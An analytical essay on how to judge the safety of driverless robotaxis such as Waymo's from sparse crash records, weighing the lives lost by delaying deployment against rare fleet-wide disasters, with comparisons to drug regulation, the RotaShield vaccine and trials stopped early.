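An average stabilizes quickly when no single event can change it much. Losses are heavy-tailed when very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore, so one of them can exceed all the earlier harm. Suppose accidents with ten times as many deaths are ten times rarer. For every 1,000 accidents that kill one person, there are 100 that kill ten, ten that kill 100 and one that kills 1,000. Each size accounts for 1,000 deaths, so a record that missed the largest accident would leave out a quarter of the total. If accidents ten times as large were only five times rarer, the largest would account for more deaths than any other size.

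Ordinary road crashes don't follow this pattern, because only a few people can be in the way of one car. Heavy tails are a concern for driverless fleets mainly because one fault can affect many cars at once, which is called common-cause failure. Suppose an update made Waymo's cars 100 times as dangerous as human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have about 12 serious crashes a day. In less than five days, these would outnumber the 55 serious crashes that Waymo says it has avoided over its whole history.

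Waymo would surely notice such a fault on the first day and stop the cars, which would greatly limit the damage. Fast detection would help less with a fault that lay dormant until a rare condition, such as an ice storm, triggered it in every car in a city within the same hour. How much weight to give that possibility depends on the standard of proof, but a record without a disaster doesn't justify dismissing it.

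*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) discusses another kind of heavy tail, in the situations that confuse a car. Suppose there are 1,000 different hazards, each of which arises only once in 10 billion miles. Together they arise once every 10 million miles. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, about 27 of them would have appeared, nearly all for the first time. Fixing each one perfectly would have removed less than 3% of the danger, and further driving would keep revealing new hazards at almost the same rate.

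Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had such a surprise in 2023. Earlier that year, it had published comparisons in which its cars crashed less often than human drivers. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise car. The car then rolled 20 feet to the curb, dragging the pedestrian. Moving out of traffic is often sensible after a collision, but not with a person under the car, and a human driver would probably have stayed put.

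This crash would have added one injury crash to the count and barely changed Cruise's average. A single crash can't prove that the average was wrong, but this one revealed a dangerous behavior that the average could not have predicted. Cruise suspended its operations that month and paid the pedestrian a settlement of roughly $10 million. California fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024. Much of the damage to Cruise came from its handling of the crash, which no safety statistic would have measured.

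### Evidence that doesn't depend on mileage

Engineers in other fields often have to judge the risk of events they have never seen. They begin with fault analysis, working out which combinations of failures would cause a disaster and how likely each is. Suppose a car has two braking systems, and each fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail on one trip in 100 million. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both systems, such as a shared software error, both will fail on about one trip in a million. The shared cause then accounts for 99% of the risk, and improving either system by itself would barely reduce that risk. A fault analysis can reveal this before anyone is hurt, if the engineers have thought of the shared cause.

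Simulation lets engineers test how a system handles hazards such as earthquakes, ice storms or a thousand simultaneous requests for remote help without endangering anyone, but they have to know what to simulate. Koopman and Wagner imagine a company that simulates 10 billion miles using data from 100 million miles of driving on real roads. A hazard that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from that data. If it is absent, replaying the data 100 times won't produce it.

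Reconstructed crashes avoid some of this problem because they begin with events that killed people. In *Waymo simulated real-world crashes to prove its self-driving cars can prevent deaths*, Hawkins describes how the company simulated its car in fatal crashes from a decade of human driving in Arizona. Waymo reports that its car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is direct evidence about deaths, which the road record can't yet supply, and it supports Piper's view that the cars would prevent many of them. But the sample leaves out crashes that only a computer would cause, such as the Cruise dragging, so the study is much better evidence about the deaths these cars would prevent than about the deaths they would cause.

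Near misses can reveal those new dangers. Aviation safety relies heavily on them, and Koopman and Wagner want driverless-car companies to investigate and fix their causes without waiting for a death. According to Understanding AI, the two passengers in the pickup truck that fell in the US 101 crash reported only back pain and declined to go to the hospital. The crash is minor in the injury record, if it appears there at all, but an engineer should treat it almost as seriously as a fatal one. Near misses are less useful for estimating a death rate, because nobody knows how many a driverless fleet has for each death, and the ratio for human drivers may not apply.

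Koopman and Wagner accept that all this evidence will leave considerable doubt. Only deploying the cars can remove that doubt, but the doubt is also a reason not to deploy them. They propose that companies test as much as is practicable, show that the expected level of safety is acceptable, and then use close monitoring to make up for what testing couldn't show. This is a notable concession from Koopman, one of the industry's most persistent critics. It means a short record can't by itself be a reason to wait.

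Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to combine engineering evidence with a record of safe driving. A reviewer begins with a limited statement of belief, such as being 90% sure that the cars' death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The method then fills in everything the reviewer hasn't specified in the least favorable way. It assumes that if the reviewer is right, the death rate is exactly a tenth of the human rate, and that if the reviewer is wrong, it is barely above the human rate, where a run without deaths is weakest as evidence against it. For a record with no deaths, the odds that the cars are no worse than people become:

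new odds = old odds × e^(0.9 × human death rate × miles)

The reviewer's 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and 95% corresponds to 19 to 1. Moving from 90% to 95% takes about 66 million miles without a death, compared with 238 million under the rule of three. A reviewer who began at 50% would need about 260 million miles, so good engineering evidence can replace a great deal of driving.

The same calculation is much less encouraging for fleet-wide disasters. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the yearly chance of one is at most 0.1%, and wants to be sure it is no higher than 1%. Six years without a disaster would raise the reviewer's confidence from 90% to only 90.5%. Almost all of that confidence has to come from the fault analysis, the simulations and the near misses, so a regulator checking it needs to see that evidence as well as the crash data.

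## What a delay would actually cost

Checking that evidence takes time, and if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace, more people will die because of the delay. The number of extra deaths depends on how much driving the delay holds up, how long it lasts and whether the fleet catches up afterwards. Estimates range from about one death to more than half a million, mostly because people assume very different delays.

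### RAND's 500 futures

The largest figures come from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organization. Waymo cites the report when explaining why companies should not wait for perfect technology. Kalra and Groves compared three policies, which would allow driverless cars to be sold to the public once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

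They compared the policies with a simple model that estimates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. According to *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), the user chooses the inputs, and the model does not predict them. These inputs include how fast traffic would grow anyway, how quickly the cars spread, whether people travel more because of them, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones.

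Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 combinations of inputs. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the 10% policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all of them. Over 30 years, waiting never saved more lives, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, the cars go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them more, so they reach 80% of driving in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

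A much cruder calculation gives almost the same ratio. Suppose traffic and human driving stay as they are, the cars' share of driving rises in a straight line to 80% and stops there, and any improvement is equally steady. The table shows the lives saved by 2070, in multiples of one year's road deaths.

| Policy | Years' worth of road deaths avoided |
|---|---|
| Deploy in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% in 2035 | 21.0 |
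| Wait until 2040 and deploy at 90% safer | 10.8 |
| Wait until 2025 and deploy at 90% safer | 21.6 |
| Deploy in 2020 at 10% safer, upgrade every car to 90% in 2040 | 18.4 |
| Deploy in 2020 at 10% safer, with no improvement ever | 2.4 |
| Deploy in 2020 at 50% more dangerous, reaching 90% safer in 2035 | 20.6 |

Waiting 20 years roughly halves the benefit, as in RAND's example, but waiting five years slightly increases it because the better cars spread faster. The break-even wait is about six years. The result therefore depends mainly on how long it would take to make very safe cars without selling any. Kalra and Groves think it would take a long time, because the software learns from driving. In *Waiting For Perfect Self-Driving Cars Could Cost Lives* (Gerbis, 2017), Kalra says that a huge part of the savings comes from reaching 90% years earlier. She and Groves found conditions in which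 waiting did about as well, but these required rapid improvement without widespread use, which they considered implausible.

The early cars also have to improve after people buy them. If they stayed 10% safer forever, deploying them in 2020 would save less than a quarter as many lives as waiting until 2040. The upgrade row shows that the improvement doesn't have to come from the cars' own experience, as long as it reaches the cars already on the road.

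### Knowing how safe the cars are

A policy of deploying cars when they are 10% safer requires someone to know when they have reached that point. In the model, the user just enters the number. A fleet would need to drive about 47 billion miles to show a 10% reduction in deaths, by the same test used for the mileage table in the previous section. Showing a 10% reduction in injury crashes would take about 160 million miles, which is still more than Waymo had driven without a human driver by September 2025. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached any of the thresholds.

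If the cars improve on schedule, misjudging how safe they are at first hardly changes the long-run total. In the last row of the table, the cars begin 50% more dangerous than human drivers and still deliver 98% of the benefit. With about 37,000 road deaths a year, they would also cause some 1,800 extra deaths in their first five years. The long-run total alone would therefore justify deploying cars known to be worse than human drivers, which Kalra and Groves did not propose.

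Koopman and Widen object that this reasoning exposes people on the road today to a higher risk so that later road users can be safer, and that the later benefit might never arrive. They add that anyone who makes this trade has to decide how heavily to discount future lives. Their objection is strongest when the cars start out less safe than human drivers. If the cars are safer from the first day, people on the road today don't, on average, bear a higher risk for the sake of later road users, and discounting future lives strengthens the case against waiting.

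A more practical criticism is that nobody can measure net risk accurately early in deployment, which is when the 10% policy would need the measurement. Running the model on 500 futures doesn't help, because the user supplies the safety level in each one.

An early disaster could also stop deployment altogether. Groves warned in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that if the public wasn't ready for deaths involving self-driving cars, the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". A six-month delay would save time on average if it reduced the chance of a 20-year freeze by more than 2.5 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a delay would reduce it that much. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, Cruise closed but Waymo kept growing, so that accident didn't stop deployment altogether.

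Kalra and Groves drew a milder conclusion than many people who cite them. Their report suggests that a 10% threshold may be too permissive, given what the public expects of machines, and that a "middle ground" may save the most lives. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company. RAND discloses this and says that neither the spouse nor the company influenced the work. Other people can put their own assumptions into the model, so it makes more sense to criticize the assumptions than the family tie.

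The study is also about whether to accept cars that are barely safer than human drivers, which is not the decision most cities now face with Waymo. Waymo has had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones, so it would probably pass the 75% threshold on the streets where it has a record. Even a regulator who had chosen to wait for much safer cars could therefore let it operate there now.

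### Six months without Waymo

Waymo's current driving gives a better estimate of what a delay today would do. The 55 serious crashes avoided over 271.3 million miles come to about 0.2 per million miles. At 4 million miles a week, that is one avoided every eight or nine days, in line with the estimate Waymo published in March. If the whole service stopped for six months and people drove those 104 million miles themselves, there would be about 21 more serious crashes and 320 more crashes with any injury.

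Far fewer people would die. At the national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 1.3 deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars reduce deaths as much as they reduce injury crashes, a six-month shutdown would lead to about one more death. There is little evidence on deaths, but even a fleet that never caused a death couldn't prevent more than about 1.3.

That one life matters, and so do the people badly hurt in the other crashes. But advocates often weigh a delay against all American road deaths. R Street Institute's *Slowing down driverless cars would be a fatal mistake* says a proposal to keep test cars on private tracks would mean waiting decades while nearly 40,000 people die each year. Waymo drives 4 million miles a week, about one in every 15,000 miles driven in America. If a regulator paused the service, the other 14,999 would be just as dangerous.

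Most proposals would stop much less than the whole service. The table divides the total for a six-month delay among the five cities on Waymo's hub, assuming the fleet splits its miles among them in the same proportions as it has so far.

| City | Miles in six months | Serious crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 32 million | about 12 |
| Los Angeles | 26 million | about 4 |
| Phoenix | 35 million | about 3 |
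| Austin | 8 million | 1.4 |
| Atlanta | 3 million | 0.7 |
| Total | 104 million | about 21 |

Phoenix has the most miles, but San Francisco accounts for more than half of the benefit because Waymo's benchmark for human crashes there is so high. With the lower human crash rate that Teoh and colleagues used for San Francisco, the city's benefit would shrink from 12 to about 3, and the total to about 12. Using the lower rate hardly affects whether the cars are safer, but it nearly halves the benefit lost by stopping them.

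A pause during school runs in Austin, which take up 6% of the city's hours, would lead to about one additional serious crash every six years at the present scale, or one every three years if those hours accounted for 12% of trips.

The harm from keeping the cars off freeways is harder to estimate, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets. It could even be larger than one would expect from the freeways' share of the miles, because some passengers would take the same robotaxi by a slower route through city streets, where crashes are more common.

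### When a delay compounds

The best reply to these small numbers is that they come from a small fleet, and a delay now could leave the fleet smaller than it would otherwise be for years. Suppose Waymo's mileage is growing by 50% a year, roughly the pace between late 2025 and the first half of 2026. A six-month shutdown that set the whole expansion back by six months would lead to about 145 more serious crashes over the next five years. If mileage were doubling every year, it would lead to about 570 more.

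These figures are so much higher than 21 because a setback of this kind removes six months of driving from the end of the period, when the fleet is largest. RAND's totals are high for the same reason, since a late start removes years of near-universal use of very safe cars. Someone who believes a pause in one city today will push back the entire national transition can reasonably count some of those future lives, but they need a reason to think the delay will last.

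If the fleet instead caught up with its old path within a year of restarting, the delay would lead to about 29 more serious crashes at 50% growth and 37 more at 100%. Whether it could catch up depends on what limits its growth. Factories can keep building cars during a pause, and engineers can keep working on the software. But investors might leave, and a company that had lost six months of revenue from its driverless cars might have to cancel orders.

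When a single city refuses, the company can also send its cars elsewhere. If Waymo is short of cars, a refusal in Boston may mean more robotaxis in Phoenix, and the country loses only the difference in how much harm the cars would have prevented in each city. If Waymo has spare cars but lacks permission to run them elsewhere, the country loses all the harm reduction Boston would have had. Advocates who put a number on a city's delay should say which case they think applies.

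A delay can also compound by slowing the cars' learning. This effect was large in RAND's analysis, where cars began 10% safer than people and had 80 percentage points still to gain. Waymo's cars have less room to improve, since even perfect cars would only raise the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 100%, and a delay in one city wouldn't stop the company from collecting data in others. The loss could be larger in conditions the cars haven't met, such as snow, but a company can gain some experience of those in supervised tests before it carries passengers.

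### More driving

The estimates so far assume that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile someone would have driven. Zipper argues that driverless cars will also create new driving. People may take more and longer trips when they can work or watch a film on the way, and privately owned cars might make daily commutes of several hours bearable or drive around empty. In his example, cars that are 20% safer but increase total driving by 30% cause 4% more crashes:

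0.80 × 1.30 = 1.04

Koopman tells Zipper that countries should judge road safety by deaths per person, because making each mile safer doesn't reduce that number if people travel enough extra miles.

Zipper's arithmetic is right for a future in which driverless cars do all the driving, but the example depends on the 20%. The increase that cancels the benefit is easy to calculate:

break-even driving = 1 ÷ (1 − reduction in crashes per mile)

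Driving would have to rise to 1.25 times its old level to offset a 20% reduction, 3.1 times to offset the 68% reduction that IIHS found, and 5.6 times to offset Waymo's 82%.

Waymo's own answer, a rise of over 80%, is therefore much too low for the driving that robotaxis replace. But it refers to all driving, and for that it is far too high in a city where robotaxis are still rare. If they replaced 1% of the city's miles, they could cancel their benefit by driving another 4.6 miles for each mile replaced, which would raise the city's total by only 4.6%.

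Waymo also cites studies in which shared driverless cars reduce total driving. Whether total driving rises or falls, miles that don't replace human driving can make a delay much less harmful, even if the cars still prevent crashes overall. Koopman notes that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is empty. If the same were true everywhere Waymo operates, and a third of the occupied miles replaced train journeys or trips nobody would otherwise have made, only a third of the fleet's miles would replace human driving. If we count those alternatives as having no risk, a six-month shutdown would then lead to about 6 more serious crashes, compared with 21 in the simple calculation. If nearly all the passengers would have taken an Uber, which also drives empty between fares, the figure would stay close to 21.

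Zipper worries that politicians who expect driverless cars to solve the problem may put off speed cameras, safer streets and other measures that are known to work. People would also die because of those delays, and Zipper thinks many of the measures would be quicker and cheaper. The Argument replies that allowing Waymo costs taxpayers nothing and doesn't prevent a city from building bike lanes. That is a good answer to the claim that cities should choose between them, but a mayor can still use robotaxis as an excuse to put off the other measures.

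### The drug lag

Economists and doctors had a similar argument about medicines in the 1970s. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. The number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman weighed the useful drugs that patients had lost against the money they had saved on useless ones. He estimated that, on balance, the law hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases would have.

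Critics questioned how much of the decline the law had caused. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which had no such law, though the fall there was smaller. That suggests American regulation was responsible for only part of the loss. Critics also objected that Peltzman had inferred the value of drugs from what people bought, even though doctors and patients often couldn't tell whether a drug worked, which was a reason for the law.

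Peltzman's estimate was in dollars, but others counted lives. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, showed that many drugs reached British patients years before they reached Americans, a gap that became known as the drug lag. He estimated that the heart drug practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. But Wardell was right about beta blockers, the class of drugs that includes practolol. Large trials in the early 1980s found that other beta blockers reduced deaths after heart attacks.

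The delay in approving beta blockers probably led to many deaths, but it also spared Americans practolol, a harmful drug in that class. Similarly, an estimate for driverless cars in general is weak support for one company's cars, because it may not hold for them.

Doctors could trace practolol's injuries to the drug because the injuries were unusual. But people who died because they didn't have a beta blocker died of heart attacks, as many others did, and nothing on their death certificates would have suggested that a regulator was involved. The extra death from a six-month Waymo shutdown would be just as hard to identify. Chance alone typically changes the yearly total of road deaths by about 200, so a regulator who wants to count the extra death has to estimate it beforehand.

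## How strong the proof must be when harm is rare but severe

A regulator who has estimated the deaths from a delay still has to set a standard of proof, which is how probable it must be that a system does net good before it goes into use. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence alone can't set such a standard. Scientists never verify a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory should demand more certainty when checking a drug for a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than when checking belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that their first bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

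Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgments as part of their job. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the stakes matter but thought scientists should leave the decision to others. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be probable enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, so a scientist who just declares the batch safe can't serve both the veterinarian and the physician. Jeffrey wanted the scientist to give both the probability and let each decide.

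Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted a hypothesis about what that probability is. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted that his view faced serious difficulties and might not survive them. Dressel counts Rudner's reasoning among the most prominent arguments against value-free science and examines whether it refutes that ideal.

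Both men thought that the same evidence can justify one action and not another, which is the important point for deployment. Jeffrey's division of labor also works well for safety records. Waymo's engineers know more than anyone else about how likely their cars are to fail, but they have no special authority over how much risk a city should accept. If the company tells a city only that the cars are safe enough, it has made both judgments, and the city can't check them separately.

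### The threshold

Jeffrey used a standard rule for such choices, the Bayes criterion. It tells the decision-maker to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products for each action, and choose the action with the higher total. Suppose a system does good worth G if it turns out well and harm worth L if it turns out badly, and p is the probability that it turns out badly. Deploying it is better than not deploying it when

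(1 − p) × G > p × L

which is the same as

p < G ÷ (G + L)

| Harm if the system is bad | Deploy if the probability that it is bad is below |
|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% |
| 99 times the gain | 1% |

Only the ratio of L to G matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on an injury.

Ordinary crash risk belongs near the top of this table. If a robotaxi service would either halve a city's serious crashes or raise them by half, the possible gain and loss are equal, so someone who counts every crash the same should allow the service if it is more likely than not to be safer. Someone who thinks causing a crash is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one would want the probability of an increase to be below 9%. Waymo easily meets this stricter standard on the streets in its record, because neither chance nor the known errors in the benchmark could explain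 its lower crash rate. The lower rows of the table are for harms that don't appear in that record.

### A disaster that has not happened

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars avoid about 42 serious crashes a year. Now imagine a fleet-wide failure that causes 1,000. In a year with such a failure, the service would do net harm of 958 crashes, so the highest acceptable yearly probability is

42 ÷ (42 + 958) = 4.2%

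A disaster that wipes out 24 years of benefit has to happen less than once every 24 years. The table gives the same calculation for disasters of other sizes.

| Serious crashes in the disaster | It cancels the benefit if it happens more often than |
|---|---|
| 12 | 3.5 times a year |
| 100 | once in 2.4 years |
| 1,000 | once in 24 years |
| 10,000 | once in 240 years |

If a faulty update made Waymo's cars 100 times as dangerous as human drivers, they would cause about twelve serious crashes in a day. Waymo could have three such days a year and still prevent more serious crashes than it caused, although no regulator would put up with it. For a failure to cause 1,000 serious crashes, about a quarter of the nearly 4,000 cars that Waymo recalled in 2026 would have to crash badly before anyone could stop them. A software fault could hardly do that unless something triggered it in every car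 at once. The number of cars doesn't limit the harm, though, if a stuck fleet blocks ambulances after an earthquake.

The road record can't show whether the yearly probability of a 1,000-crash disaster is above or below 4%. By the rule of three, six years without one limit the rate to at most about 0.5 a year, which is at most a 39% chance of one or more in any given year. Lowering that limit to 4.2% would take about 70 clean years with essentially the same system. The human crash rate for San Francisco is one of the largest disputes about the headline number, but settling it wouldn't help much either. If the lower rate is right, the yearly benefit is about 24 serious crashes and the threshold drops to 2.4%. That changes the threshold by less than a factor of two, while the probability of the disaster could still be anywhere between zero and 39%.

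The judgment therefore depends on how far the reviewer trusts the engineering evidence. Suppose the company's engineers put the yearly probability at 0.1%, and a reviewer is 90% confident in their analysis. If the analysis is wrong, the reviewer assumes the worst that the record allows. The overall probability is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 39% = 4.0%

which is just low enough. With 80% confidence it would be 7.9%, and the service would fail. Nearly all of the risk in this calculation comes from the possibility that the analysis is mistaken, so an independent check of the analysis would be worth far more than work to bring the engineers' estimate down from 0.1% to 0.01%. The 39% is also very pessimistic. If a mistaken analysis meant a true probability of 5%, a reviewer with only 50% confidence in the engineers would still arrive at 2.6%.

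The disaster might also shut the service down, which would add to the harm done to its victims. If the shutdown lasted ten years, human drivers would have about 420 serious crashes that the cars would have avoided, and the threshold would fall to about 3%.

### RotaShield

American health officials had to make a decision of this kind in 1999 about RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in small children. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) reports that a few vaccinated infants in the trials had developed intussusception, in which the intestine folds into itself and can become blocked, but too few to establish a link. The package insert listed it as a possible side effect. Less than a year after the vaccine's introduction, the national reporting system had 15 cases, and officials suspended vaccination.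 A national study then estimated the extra risk at about 1 in 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew the vaccine.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines to run trials large enough to rule out a risk of that size. Each trial enrolled between 60,000 and 70,000 infants, about half of whom received a placebo. By the rule of three, if 30,000 vaccinated infants have no extra cases, that is just enough to rule out a risk above 1 in 10,000. Neither trial found an increase, and the FDA licensed both vaccines. Surveillance later found a smaller risk in some countries, roughly 1 to 6 in 100,000, which the trials were too small to rule out. Expert bodies still recommended both vaccines. Yen and colleagues estimate that vaccinating one year's births in Mexico prevents 663 deaths from rotavirus and causes two from intussusception.

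*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) calls the American withdrawal prudent because few American children died of rotavirus. The next vaccine arrived seven years later, and the withdrawal is less clearly prudent if one counts deaths. *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (National Research Council and Institute of Medicine, 2011) cites an estimate of 55,000 hospital admissions and 20 to 40 deaths a year. RotaShield prevented 70% to 90% of severe cases in trials, so giving it to all of the roughly four million babies born each year might have prevented 14 to 36 deaths. It would also have caused about 400 cases of intussusception. About one of those 400 infants would have died, at the death rate implied by Yen and colleagues' American figures for the later vaccines.

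These figures leave out the effect on public confidence in vaccination as a whole. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk*, a 2012 history of the decision based on meeting transcripts and interviews with former officials, found that concern for this confidence influenced officials significantly. If parents had started refusing the measles vaccine too, the harm could have been much larger than any RotaShield itself would have caused. Such a loss belongs in L, but it is hard to estimate and easy to exaggerate, so officials who rely on it should at least say roughly how large they think it is.

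The case for the vaccine was far stronger in Africa and Asia, where rotavirus killed about 500,000 children a year. With some 100 million births a year there, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would have meant 10,000 cases of intussusception. Even if all of them had been fatal and the vaccine had prevented only half of the rotavirus deaths, it would have saved 25 children for each one it killed. Bhan and Green write that the failure to test and use it in poor countries "may have cost millions of lives".

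An estimate of millions of lives lost is probably too high. Nobody had shown how well RotaShield worked in low-income countries. *WHO policy development processes for a new vaccine* reports that trials had begun in Africa and Asia but stopped around the time the vaccine was withdrawn. *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* lists the shortage of such data, along with political and ethical concerns, among the reasons the vaccine had poor prospects there. Price and delivery would also have been obstacles. By July 2011, two newer vaccines were on the market, but no low-income country had adopted either one. The loss is still terrible if RotaShield would have reached one child in ten and prevented half of the deaths among them, because it would then have saved about 25,000 lives a year, or a quarter of a million over a decade.

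Some governments were reluctant even to test a product that the United States had withdrawn. Like Jeffrey's veterinarian, they relied on a verdict that someone else had reached for a different purpose. The same could happen with robotaxis if places with much more dangerous roads copied a cautious city's refusal to allow them.

### Different diseases, different standards

A drug trial normally has to keep the probability of approving a drug that doesn't work below 2.5%. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out that drug regulators borrowed this kind of convention from other industries, especially manufacturing, the setting of Rudner's belt-buckle example. Montazerhodjat and Lo asked which error rate would do patients the least harm overall. They weighed the harm from approving a useless drug with side effects against the harm from rejecting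 a drug that works, and based the weights on American data about the burden of each disease.

The best error rate varies widely by disease. The final version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts it at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The 2015 version gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Only about 1% of people with the most advanced stage of pancreatic cancer survived five years, so a useless drug would do them little harm compared with missing one that worked.

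The p in the threshold is the probability that an approved drug doesn't work, whereas these error rates are the probability of approving a drug if it doesn't work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, half of which work, in trials that detect 80% of the working ones at the conventional error rate of 2.5%. Regulators would approve 400 working drugs and about 13 useless ones, so p would be about 3%. If they raised the error rate to 25% in the same trials, they would approve about 492 working drugs and 125 useless ones, and p would be about 20%. The change is worthwhile if rejecting a working drug is at least 1.2 times as bad as approving a useless one, as it surely is for a fatal disease with no other treatment.

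The 39,000 road deaths a year do not justify a similarly relaxed standard for driverless cars, because the standard should depend on how badly off people are without the new system. A person taking a taxi faces far less danger than a person with pancreatic cancer. At the national rate, a five-mile car trip has about a 1 in 16 million chance of involving a death, and the yearly total is high because Americans drive so much. A traveler therefore has a great deal to lose from an unfamiliar danger. The comparison with drugs also leaves out bystanders, since a bad robotaxi can run over people who never agreed to the risk, while a bad drug harms the patients who take it.

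In practice, the FDA already accepts a greater risk that a drug will prove ineffective when patients have few other treatments, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Its formal methods have changed less. Bayesian trials can take prior evidence into account, but *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) noted that the first approach the agency's guidance offered for designing them was still to calibrate them to the conventional error rate.

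### Trials that stop early

Slotkin compared Waymo's results with a trial that researchers end early because the treatment is clearly working. Researchers normally decide before such a trial begins how often they will check the data and what result would justify stopping, because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. With five checks at the usual 5% significance level, a useless treatment has about a 14% chance of appearing to work at least once, so many stopping rules require much stronger evidence at the early checks.

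A trial that stops early also tends to overstate the benefit, because it is most likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. The ratio of the relative risk in the stopped trials to that in the others was 0.71 overall, 0.37 for stopped trials with fewer than 200 events, and 0.88 for those with more than 500. At the overall ratio, a treatment that reduced risk by 20% in the other trials would, on average, have appeared to reduce it by 43% in the stopped ones. The gap remained even when trials had set their stopping rules in advance.

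Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010) objected in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* that trials stop early because their results are large, so sorting trials by whether they stopped early is bound to show a difference, whether or not the method is biased. In the same exchange of letters, Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that early stopping overstates benefits but called the problem modest and easy to correct. Bassler and colleagues replied that the ratio was still 0.85 when they compared the stopped trials with all trials together. The objection about sorting is good, so 0.71 is more useful as a pessimistic correction than as a measure of bias.

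Even the harshest correction leaves Waymo with a large advantage. A 91% reduction means a relative risk of 0.09. Dividing that by 0.37 gives 0.24, which is still a 76% reduction. The same correction turns 95% into 86%. There is little reason to apply the full correction, because Waymo kept counting after its results looked good. Its recorded mileage has nearly tripled since Slotkin's essay, and the reduction has grown. If a lucky moment had produced the 91%, the additional miles would probably have lowered it.

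The comparison with a clinical trial is weaker for harm that is rare or slow to appear. Stopping a trial early leaves less time for such harm to show up, and the harm from Dengvaxia took about two years to do so. Bassler and colleagues argue that the committee overseeing a trial owes future patients accurate information about risks as well as benefits.

Slotkin's case is better than the medical one in one respect. Researchers who end a trial and give everyone the drug lose their comparison group, but a city that lets in more robotaxis will still have plenty of human drivers to compare them with, and the larger fleet will produce evidence faster.

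### Decisions that nobody can undo

How much evidence to wait for also depends on whether the decision is reversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this in 1974, using the example of wild land. A developer who leaves a valley alone this year can still build on it next year, but can't restore it after building. If better information is coming, keeping the choice open has value even for someone who doesn't mind risk, and a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves that value out.

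Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of preventing 100 serious injuries a year and a 10% chance of causing 500 a year. A year of testing or a year of use would reveal which it does. The table gives the expected result over ten years.

| Policy | Serious injuries prevented, on average |
|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw it | 400 |
| Test for a year, then deploy only if it is good | 810 |
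| Deploy now, and withdraw it after a year if it is bad | 850 |

Deploying has a positive expected value in every case. But waiting for the test has twice the expected value of deploying now if the system can't be withdrawn later, and slightly less than deploying now if withdrawal is easy. The advantage of waiting also depends on learning something from the test. If the system can't be withdrawn and a year of testing would reveal nothing, waiting that year before deploying would prevent only 360 injuries.

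A company can take robotaxis off the road within hours, though this would become harder if people sold their own cars or cities cut bus routes because robotaxis had replaced them. Withdrawing the robotaxis after the first year is a good remedy if they injure people steadily, but if all the harm comes in one night, the company has to withdraw them beforehand. It can do that only if someone notices a warning, which is another reason to investigate near misses.

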